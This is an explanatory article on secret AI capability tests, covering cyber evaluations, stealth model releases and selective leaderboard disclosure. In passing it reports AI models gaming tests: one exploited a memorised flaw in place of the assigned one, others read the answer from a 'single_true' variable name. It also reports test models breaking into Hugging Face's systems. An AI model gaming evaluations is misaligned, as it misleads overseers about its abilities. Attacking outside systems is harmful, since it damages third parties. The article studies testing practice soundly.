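# Secret and hidden tests of AI capabilities, and the rules on disclosing them

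## What a capability test is and which parts of it can be kept secret

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, rather than what it usually does or what its developer allows it to do. For example, a chatbot that declines to write a computer virus may still be able to write one. AI developers, government institutes and specialised outside firms all run these tests. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which laws define by the amount of computing used to train them or by similar thresholds. Much of the testing happens before a developer offers a model to the public, and is called pre-deployment testing.

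Testers often keep part of a capability test secret, such as the questions, the model's name or the scores, and sometimes nobody outside knows that the test took place. What they can hide depends on how the test is designed. Tests of whether a model can find flaws in software are a useful example because developers have described several of them in detail. This ability also matters in itself, because knowing about a flaw helps both the people who repair a program and the people who attack it. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), by November 2026 AI agents (models that work through software tools over many steps) had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real programs without human help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did the same within months.

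### The stages of a test

Testers begin by choosing the tasks. They can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 920 real flaws in 139 open-source projects. An agent has to find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggers it, and write a repair. *ExploitGym* (2026) instead tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into an exploit, which is a working attack. *SWE-Test* (2026) divides the skill of finding flaws into reading the code, working out which inputs the program accepts, constructing and running such inputs, and correcting the approach after each failure.

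Descriptions and repairs of old flaws are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training, a problem evaluators call contamination. An analysis cited in *SWE-Test* put the rate of leaked solutions at about 14% for one frontier model on an older benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clear case. (A system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.) On one task, Astra received the description of a flaw in V8, the engine that runs web page scripts in the Chrome browser, and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to break in. OpenAI warned that Astra's 100% score on the benchmark containing this task might be inflated, and built a second set from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

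In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had the company's new model search for "zero-days", flaws that nobody knew about and that the model therefore cannot have memorised. They concentrated on errors in how programs handle the computer's memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm these reliably. The US standards agency NIST hides the test questions instead. Its voluntary testing programme of July 2026 gives models blind data, starting with image analysis (Defense One, 2026). This is meant to keep models from seeing the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

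The next step is to prepare the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the requests the models don't refuse. Testers learn little about a model's ability when it refuses, so they switch the filters off or use a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses. OpenAI used such a version for its most sensitive biological tests of Astra. The public does not get this version, so an outsider needs the developer's cooperation to repeat the test.

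Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or the removal of safeguards. Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

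Testers' effort therefore affects the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the same model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. AISI added that its network had no active defenders, so the result does not show whether the model could attack a well-defended one. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the software around the model and the set-up of the closed environment among the things that complicate tests of agents.

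Two tests of Astra show how hard it can be to compare results. OpenAI gave the model web access, up to 64 sub-agents and no expert hints, and asked it to break into a widely used browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to the system card. Its tests were run without internet access and on other targets. OpenAI has not named the browser or published the detailed configuration, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the difference comes from the set-up.

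Testers then score these attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the third tier once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully updated targets. Human experts also reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

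Graders can also be wrong. When OpenAI used the 183 flaws in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), it found that the public grading program could not trace causes accurately enough, so it added a second agent to audit the results. Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. On the V8 benchmark that Astra completed, a model earns full marks for a flaw if at least one of five attempts fully succeeds.

The developer must then decide how to act on the score. OpenAI measures its models against the Preparedness Framework, its own set of risk thresholds. A model reaches the highest level in cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can devise working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company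 could not rule out this level for Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company was also delaying the model's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with added safeguards and rated it Critical. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at building attacks one of the main reasons for this restriction.

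Developers report test results last, usually in a system card. OpenAI opens its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) by describing it as a detailed account of the company's work on the model's safety risks before deployment. Developers also publish results in blog posts, and they leave some information out of both.

### Six things to hide, and from whom

A tester can hide that a test takes place, which model is tested, the questions, the method, the results, or the decision that follows. Hiding one does not require hiding the others. For example, on 4 November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* set out the stages, cost and findings of a large search for flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, but referred to the model only as "our cyber model". The agents produced 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them, as iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts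 on unpatched systems as good as root* reported. They ended with 948 distinct flaws and a working attack for each. A day later OpenAI announced the model by name in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that independent verification of the company's results remained limited.

A test can also be kept secret from different audiences. These include the general public, users who become test subjects when a company measures a model on people using its product, and rival developers and the government, which have their own reasons to want the information. The model is also an audience, because what it can learn about a test may change its score. OpenAI ran into this problem with a biology test in which exactly one of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The testers did not tell the model how many would bind, but some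 interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

In the table below, a dot means that the tester in the example hides the item from that audience. A blank doesn't indicate whether the item is hidden. The first two rows describe general practices, and the others describe real cases.

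| What the tester hides | Example | Public | Users tested | Rivals | Government | Model |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| That a test takes place | A company tries a new model on some users of a live product and tells nobody | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Which model | A company offers a "stealth model" under a code name | ● | ● | ● | | |
| The questions | NIST tests models on blind data | ● | | ● | | ● |
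| The method | OpenAI withholds the detailed configuration of its browser test | ● | | ● | | |
| The results | Carlini and colleagues give details of unrepaired flaws only to those who can repair them | ● | | ● | | |
| The decision | OpenAI announces Astra's release but publishes only a summary of the safeguards report behind it | ● | | ● | | |

Governments appear here as an audience, though they also run tests of their own, some of them classified.

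### Secrecy and concealment

Secrecy, in the narrow sense, means that others know the tester is withholding something, while concealment means that they don't know there is anything to withhold. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele made this distinction in 1988, using the terms "shallow" and "deep" secret, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied it to governments. For example, a boss's closed meeting about an employee is a shallow secret if she knows it took place and a deep one if she has no idea that it did.

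The unnamed browser in the Astra system card is a case of secrecy because every reader can see that the name is missing. A test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 was hidden more deeply. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems and made the attack public. About a week later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unnamed one, which it had been running on an internal cybersecurity test with their refusals reduced. OpenAI made the connection only after an investigation. Until then, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not the test. Companies do not announce every internal run, so outsiders may not know about a test even if no one means to deceive them. Scheppele's stricter definition requires that the keeper of a secret withhold it on purpose.

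People who know of a gap can ask about it or decide not to bother. Unredacted (2010), a blog on access to government records, pointed out that people who file freedom-of-information requests will find it hard to request a document they don't know exists. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are unjust unless the keeper has a compelling reason. As Pozen observes, she left little room for harmless ones, such as a surprise party.

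Pozen also treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon. The name of OpenAI's cyber model stayed hidden for a day after the results appeared, but readers knew throughout that a model existed. Carlini and colleagues made their secret shallower by publishing hashes (short codes computed from the hidden reports). Readers therefore know that the reports exist and can later check that nobody has altered them.

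### The norm of openness and the reasons for departing from it

Scientists have long treated openness as the default and secrecy as something that needs a reason. In the classic statement of this view, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he inferred from what scientists praise and condemn. One of them, which he called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, makes findings the property of the whole community and leaves the discoverer only recognition. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," he wrote. His example of a breach was Henry Cavendish, who drew disapproval for keeping important discoveries to himself, although he gained nothing by it. Present-day advocates of open science prefer the word "communality", as in BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos*.

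Merton described an ideal, and practice has always been more mixed. Mallick's *Counter Norms* describes an opposing norm of secrecy, under which scientists protect their newest findings until they have secured publication, a patent or an application. AI model testing has few settled customs for either openness or secrecy. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

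Testers who keep parts of a test secret usually cite valid measurement, commercial advantage or the danger of misuse. Secrecy can protect valid measurement because, once questions and answers are public, a model may score well from memory. This is a reason to hide the questions, and sometimes the existence of the test, but it gives little reason to hide a score.

Commercial advantage is a reason to keep more parts of a test secret. Competitors can learn from an unreleased model's score how far its maker has come, and they could copy a good elicitation method. Of the reasons for secrecy, this one conflicts most directly with Merton's norm, because it treats knowledge as private property.

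Developers of flaw-finding models cite the danger of misuse more openly than any other reason for withholding details. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unrepaired, and a detailed description would have helped attackers. They conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. OpenAI said it withheld the configurations and attack methods of its browser and operating-system tests to protect systems that may still be vulnerable. Withholding such details can also serve a second purpose, because they would interest a rival that wanted to run the tests on its own model.

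## Releasing a new model without naming its maker

A developer can test a new model in public while hiding only who made it. It offers the model under a code name, watches how strangers use or rate it, and may later say that it made the model. Programmers call a model released this way a stealth model. Its maker's identity is what Scheppele calls a shallow secret, because everyone can see that a name is missing. The main channels are two websites, Arena and OpenRouter. On Arena, visitors choose between two answers without knowing which models produced them. On OpenRouter, programmers send their own work to a free model from an unnamed company.

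### Votes between two unnamed answers

The research group LMSYS started Arena under the name Chatbot Arena, and the site later became LMArena. A visitor types a question, receives two answers side by side from unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site shows the models' names only after the vote and combines many votes into a ranking. Voters therefore judge every model blind, including those already on the market.

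An unreleased model goes through the same steps, except that its real name stays hidden even after the vote. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the LMSYS policy that allowed this. Under the policy, a model counted as unreleased if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) were not open and no public service offered it. A maker could therefore test a model this way only until it launched the model.

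The site's operators know who made the model, and the maker learns how often voters preferred the model's answers to competitors' answers. Each vote records one person's opinion of one answer, so votes are weak evidence of whether the model can finish a long programming job. A maker can also distort the ranking by entering many versions and publishing only the best score.

Alibaba used a similar site for a video generator in the spring of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark describes the release in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article on anonymous public tests by well-known companies. The model, called HappyHorse, appeared without a company name on the Video Arena of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It overtook models from ByteDance and Kuaishou to reach first place, and Alibaba claimed it after several days of discussion.

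### Real work for a code-named model

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to dozens of models through one gateway. For a stealth release, the maker gives OpenRouter access to the model for a limited trial. OpenRouter removes the obvious clues to the maker and lists the model for free under a code name, which usually ends in "Alpha". Programmers select it in the tools they already use, and OpenRouter passes each request to the maker's servers and returns the answer. When the maker claims the model, OpenRouter adds the real name to the old listing and directs users to the official version.

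During the trial, OpenRouter and the maker know whose model it is, but the users don't. The maker learns things that a fixed set of test questions would not show. GeekPark's examples include whether the model gets stuck in a real code base or still remembers its goal after hours of work, and whether the service stays stable at busy times. The pattern of use also helps the maker decide whom to sell the model to and at what price.

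The largest of these trials began on 20 August 2026, when a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. It came from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI. According to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026), it processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in six days, roughly 2.3 times as many as the next-largest launch on the site. In a statement carried by Eastmoney's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026), Z.ai said that it ran the trial to collect broad and professional feedback, and that Chinese-made chips handled all the requests. News Anyway reports that Z.ai used software to make up for these chips' limited memory and bandwidth. The trial therefore tested the company's computing equipment under heavy load as well as the model.

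### What users agree to

OpenRouter sets the rules in its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), whose current version dates from 14 September, after Ox Alpha's trial. The contract gives users free access in return for the content they provide, which OpenRouter may collect and share with the model's maker. If a model's listing includes a notice of training, the maker logs the content in full and keeps it. The maker may use the content only to train, evaluate and improve that model.

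OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a hashed identifier and forbids makers from identifying the user. But according to the contract, any personal data in a request goes to the maker, so the hash doesn't protect a name inside a document.

The maker can ask OpenRouter to withhold its name, and the contract does not promise that anyone will ever reveal it. Users guarantee that they have every permission needed to send their material to this unnamed company. They also agree not to submit health or financial information, reverse engineer the model, or spread "confidential technical information" about its performance. The contract does not define this phrase, so users cannot be sure that they are allowed to publish test scores.

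Each model also has its own notice, and the notices differ on what happens to users' requests ("prompts") and the model's answers ("completions"):

- For a model listed in March 2026, OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) warned that the provider logged all prompts and completions and might use them to improve the model.
- For the August trial, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) stated that the provider kept prompts and completions but did not train on them.
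- For two models listed in September, Union Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha, OpenRouter wrote that the provider "may" keep them but does not train on them. OpenRouter's *Stealth*, the page that lists current stealth models, had the same wording in November for Crouton Alpha.

A promise not to train does not rule out other uses. The notices refer users to the general contract for these, but the contract specifies a maker's rights only for models whose listings announce training. A user of Crouton Alpha therefore cannot tell from the two documents what else the maker may do with a stored prompt.

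Users of ordinary models on OpenRouter get more information and control. OpenRouter does not itself store prompts or answers unless the user agrees or the content may show child sexual abuse. It also shows how long the named company behind each model keeps data and whether the company may train on it, and links to the company's terms of service.

### How long the makers stayed anonymous

The table below gives the known cases with their dates. Most of the listing dates come from OpenRouter's pages, including its list of stealth models for autumn 2026. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* dates Pony Alpha's appearance to 6 February, and Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reports that Zhipu claimed it five days later. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) confirms Ox Alpha's identity. For Union Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha, the table gives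 the longest possible time, because OpenRouter's pages showed both names on 21 October but not when they first appeared.

| Code name | Maker and model | Listed | Named | Time anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Trial planned for two weeks |
| Pony Alpha | Z.ai, GLM-5 | 6 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 5 days |
| Hunter Alpha | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 11 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 7 days |
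| Ox Alpha | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 6 days |
| Union Alpha | Unbiased, Pareto | 16 September 2026 | By 21 October 2026 | At most 35 days |
| Space Bunny Alpha | MiniMax, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 23 September 2026 | By 21 October 2026 | At most 28 days |
| Crouton Alpha | Unknown | 3 November 2026 | Not by 8 November 2026 | At least 5 days |

GeekPark also cites Elephant Alpha, which appeared in April 2026 and turned out to be Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI. In the three cases with exact dates, the maker went unnamed for about a week. These cases may not be typical, because a company has little reason to claim a model that performed badly.

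A developer can gather a great deal of data in a week. Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens by 15 March, four days after its listing, according to OpenRouter statistics reported by Reuters. A company blog post, Build Fast with AI's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Pro Review* (2026), puts the total at over one trillion within seven days. If both figures are right, most of the use came in the last three days.

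Z.ai appears to have chosen when to reveal that it had made Ox Alpha. It confirmed the model's identity to Bloomberg on 26 August, and OpenRouter's catalogue listed the official version five hours later, according to News Anyway. The company published the weights the same day, and its shares closed more than 12% higher in the next session.

### How outsiders guess the maker

Along with the answer, a model's reply to a program includes a message ID, a count of the tokens used and, if something goes wrong, an error message. Each company formats these in its own way, so they can reveal who made the model. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenRouter's staff dealt with this when OpenAI offered them an unreleased model. They had about 24 hours to find everything that could identify the company. They disguised the error messages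 and changed the message IDs, since an ID that begins with "chatcmpl-" points to OpenAI.

The disguise fooled casual users, but more expert users recognised the model from how it split text into tokens and the format it used to call software tools, and they posted their findings on Twitter. OpenRouter's staff had expected this. According to Roo Code, they wanted to prevent accidental leaks during the two-week trial and did not count on perfect secrecy.

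Token counts are useful evidence because they are hard to disguise. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, and a maker cannot easily replace the tokenizer after training the model. Tokenizers with different vocabularies usually split the same passage into different numbers of tokens, so a tester can send identical passages to the unnamed model and to known ones and compare the counts.

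Hidden instructions that the service adds to each request complicate the comparison. If a passage has *t* tokens and the instructions have *c*, the service reports *t* + *c*. The tester can remove the unknown *c* by subtracting one passage's count from another's, which leaves a difference that depends only on the tokenizer: (*t*₁ + *c*) − (*t*₂ + *c*) = *t*₁ − *t*₂.

A programmer known as unclecode automated such comparisons in a tool called modelprint, which sends nine technical probes to an unnamed model and compares the responses with those of known models. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that, three days after Ox Alpha appeared, the tool matched it to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts after correction for added text. No other company's closest model matched more than two of the four token counts.

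Other testers found further similarities. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* cites an analysis that found a shared error code, 1214, and in which Ox Alpha's tokenizer matched that of Z.ai's GLM models in 30 out of 30 cases. Z.ai had tested a model anonymously before, under the name Pony Alpha.

People still disagreed about who made the model. Some suspected Xiaomi, which had also previewed unbranded models. One reading of the token counts pointed to a vocabulary that OpenAI developed, while The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* mentions a tokenizer analysis that suggested Microsoft's MAI models. Testers can draw different conclusions from the same kind of evidence, especially if they compare only a few passages or overlook the added text.

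Z.ai's announcement showed that modelprint had pointed to the right company but not to the exact model. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which belongs to the same family as GLM-5.3 but has a different design. It accepts images and video, whereas GLM-5.3 mainly handles text. According to News Anyway, it also needs a quarter as much working memory for text it has already processed. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, finds that it is much smaller than the earlier GLM-5.2, with 320 billion parameters (adjustable values) instead of 744 billion, and has a different arrangement of the parts that relate words to one another.

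Unclecode had warned in the tool's documentation that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." A company can run two different models on the same servers and software. Another company could build on a published model and keep its tokenizer, in which case even the family match would point to the wrong maker. Some users came closer by combining the technical match with the model's abilities. GeekPark reported before the announcement that many people suspected the model was an unreleased GLM version that could process images.

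Hunter Alpha shows how weaker clues can mislead. In a Reuters test, the chatbot described itself as a Chinese model and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Hunter Alpha's listing advertised one trillion parameters and a capacity of one million tokens, which fitted press reports about DeepSeek's forthcoming V4 model. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst called the model's way of reasoning "probably the strongest signal" and argued that a reasoning style is hard to disguise. Many users concluded that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4.

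On 18 March, Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's MiMo division, revealed that the model was an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro. Each clue had fit other makers as well as DeepSeek. Several companies may end their training data in the same month, and a model's statement about its own training can be wrong. The size and capacity matched only rumours about a product that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen. Similar training methods at two companies can produce similar reasoning styles. According to Build Fast with AI, Luo had been a leading researcher at DeepSeek, which could explain a resemblance if there was one.

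Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, had correctly told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and seemed to have a different structure. His evidence was not conclusive, since DeepSeek could have changed its tokenizer for V4. In these two cases, though, careful token comparisons were more reliable than judgements of style or the models' statements about themselves. Such comparisons can strengthen or weaken the case that a model belongs to a particular family, but only the maker or someone with inside knowledge can confirm which model it is.

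### Judgement without the brand

Supporters of anonymous releases argue that a famous name affects how people judge a model. Some users forgive a well-known company's mistakes, and others refuse to try a company they distrust. GeekPark cites OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah as saying that the Quasar Alpha trial was meant to show how people use and rate a model when they don't know its developer. This is a good reason, especially for companies with little reputation abroad. Anonymity also protects a company if the model fails. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* notes that makers can fix faults before attaching their name.

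Arena comes close to this ideal, because voters don't know which two models they are comparing. OpenRouter's trials are less blind, because users know they have chosen a mystery model and compare it with named competitors. The model is also free, so high usage may reflect its price as much as its quality. Nabil Haouam, an engineer who spoke to Reuters about Hunter Alpha, was struck by its combination of large capacity, reasoning ability and free access, since most comparable models are expensive to use at scale.

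When people guess who made a model, their view of the brand also influences their judgement again. People who believed that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4 judged it by what they expected of DeepSeek, and NDTV quotes one user who thought it too weak to be DeepSeek's. The mystery also attracts attention, and GeekPark concludes that anonymity can become a form of marketing. Hindustan Times offers a more generous explanation for the growing number of unclaimed launches by companies such as ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba, which is that anonymity gives them more freedom to experiment.

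Early test scores can add to the excitement. The programmer Ben Davis gave Ox Alpha ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and it scored above 80%. Claude Fable 5 scored 65% on the same tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52%. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few for a reliable result. SiliconANGLE reports that he then ran the full benchmark, and Ox Alpha came out roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on a middle setting. GeekPark reports that Ox Alpha scored about 63% in a larger retest by users. Public praise needs similar caution. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called Ox Alpha "very impressive", but the day before the model appeared, Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter.

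An outsider who tests a stealth model also can't easily tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the service that delivers it. The researcher Serafim Batzoglou needed 551 requests to obtain 87 usable results from Ox Alpha on INDUCTION, a test of abstract reasoning, because many requests returned errors or empty answers. He could not tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection was at fault. The maker can check its own server records to find out.

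### Data in unknown hands

Anonymity hurts users most, because they cannot find out who holds their data. OpenRouter told users of Ox Alpha that the provider kept their prompts, while OpenCode promised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. Both statements may have been true, since they concerned different routes to the model, but users could not check either.

A company that sends out its source code may care a great deal about who holds it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu (Z.ai) on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The department said in its rule that the listed companies helped to modernise China's military through AI. SiliconANGLE raised this point while Z.ai was still only the leading suspect. Users who would have avoided the company for this reason learned its name only after sending their work.

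The Next Web points out that European data protection law requires businesses to have a contract with a named processor and to assess where the data goes, and they can do neither when the model's maker is anonymous. These rules cover personal data, which can easily turn up in business documents and code. According to GeekPark, programmers on Reddit also said that a company's internal approval can take so long that the trial ends before anyone may use the model.

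The Next Web advised European users to test Ox Alpha "with nothing that matters". This protects them but makes the trial less useful to the maker, since a toy task shows less than real work. OpenRouter could reduce this conflict and still keep the test blind, because a blind test only requires hiding who made the model. It could still tell users which country the servers are in and how long the maker keeps prompts before deleting them. The notice for Ox Alpha included neither detail.

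## Testing many versions in private and publishing the best score

A company can anonymously test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena at once, without public notice. These versions are called private variants. The company sees how every variant scored and chooses which one to release, and Arena publishes scores only for released models. This allows selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and withholding others depending on the scores. A published score can summarize the votes correctly and still mislead, because readers don't know how many versions the company tried first.

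Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice from outside in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, so they had a stake in the result. They began after noticing that Arena seemed to show visitors Cohere's Aya Expanse model less often than competing models. When they asked Arena's organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing many variants in private.

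### Finding the hidden entries

Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles (comparisons between two models) and 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena appeared to remove private variants from the data it released, so the researchers looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025, their program collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models "Who are you?" Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the program did not affect the ranking. As a further precaution, the program also asked a question any model could answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

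The researchers traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They traced 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, while smaller companies such as Reka had only one each. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image questions. They found none from academic laboratories and could not identify the makers of 14 variants.

As the Hunter Alpha case showed, a model's statements about itself are weak evidence. Several of Arena's own experimental models gave OpenAI or Google as their developer, and the researchers attributed them to Arena only because they knew about the project. The evidence for Meta is also uneven, since one variant gave Meta as its developer in 73 replies, but two others did so only once each. Still, Arena did not dispute the count of 27 when it published a list of errors in the study. The count may make Meta look unusually active because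 the three months it covers came just before a major Meta release.

### How luck raises the best score

Arena turns wins and losses into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors that have not all faced each other. A model that scores *d* points higher than another should win a battle between them with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 20-point lead, it should win about 53% of the time.

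Each score is an estimate with some error, because voters differ and the number of votes is limited. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard deviation of this error, *s*, is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes between evenly matched models, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

Suppose a company enters *N* identical copies of a model whose true score is *μ*. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, copy *k* receives the score

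*X*ₖ = *μ* + *s* *Z*ₖ,

where each *Z*ₖ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company keeps the highest score. Since *μ* and *s* are the same for every copy, the highest score belongs to the copy with the largest *Z*, and its expected value is

E[max *X*ₖ] = *μ* + *s* · *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* such draws. A single draw is 0 on average, but the largest of several is usually positive. The best score therefore exceeds the truth by *s* · *m*(*N*) on average, although no copy is better than the others. The table gives the size of this error in points.

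| Identical copies | *m*(*N*) | Excess if *s* = 10 | Excess after 3,000 votes per copy (*s* = 6.3) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

The first few copies add the most, and going from 27 to 50 adds little. Singh and colleagues approximated *m*(*N*) as √(2 ln *N*), which is too high for numbers of this size. It gives 2.57 for 27 copies instead of 2.00.

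The researchers also tried this on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the scores did not really differ because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. This is correct, and if these are the usual 95% margins, chance would typically produce a gap of about 12 points between identical copies. But it also supports the researchers' argument, because chance was enough to move the same model past four competitors.

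### Luck and real improvement

Companies normally test versions that differ, so Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

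To separate the two effects, suppose the versions' true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation *t*. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *s*²), and the best one exceeds the average version's true score by *m*(*N*) · √(*t*² + *s*²). On average, a fraction *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²) of this excess is real and the rest is luck. For example, with 27 versions, *s* = 10 and *t* = 20, the winner scores about 45 points above the average version, of which about 36 are real and 9 are luck. The luck is smaller than the 20 points for identical copies because a version that is truly better is more likely to win.

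The 9 points that come from luck mislead a reader who wants to know how good the released model is. The other 36 reflect the model's quality, provided that the company releases the version it tested. Singh and colleagues count both as bias, which overstates the problem for this reader.

Even when the best of several versions really is a better model, its rank can mislead someone who is comparing companies rather than models. In one of the researchers' simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger competitor by testing several versions while the competitor entered only one. The winning model may well have been better than the competitor's single entry, but its rank would be a poor guide to which company generally builds better models.

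This distinction also helps with a dispute over the size of the effect. In the main text, Singh and colleagues report that testing 20 simulated versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though the paper's summary box gives 100 points for 10 versions. Arena replied that these figures depend on a spread in scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The derivation supports Arena. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that must come from real differences between the versions. One pair of Cohere models is too little evidence to say how much versions usually differ.

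### Extra votes and extra data

Private variants also give a company more data. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every question Arena sends to that model. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models combined, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, since the researchers' two categories add up to 38.6%.

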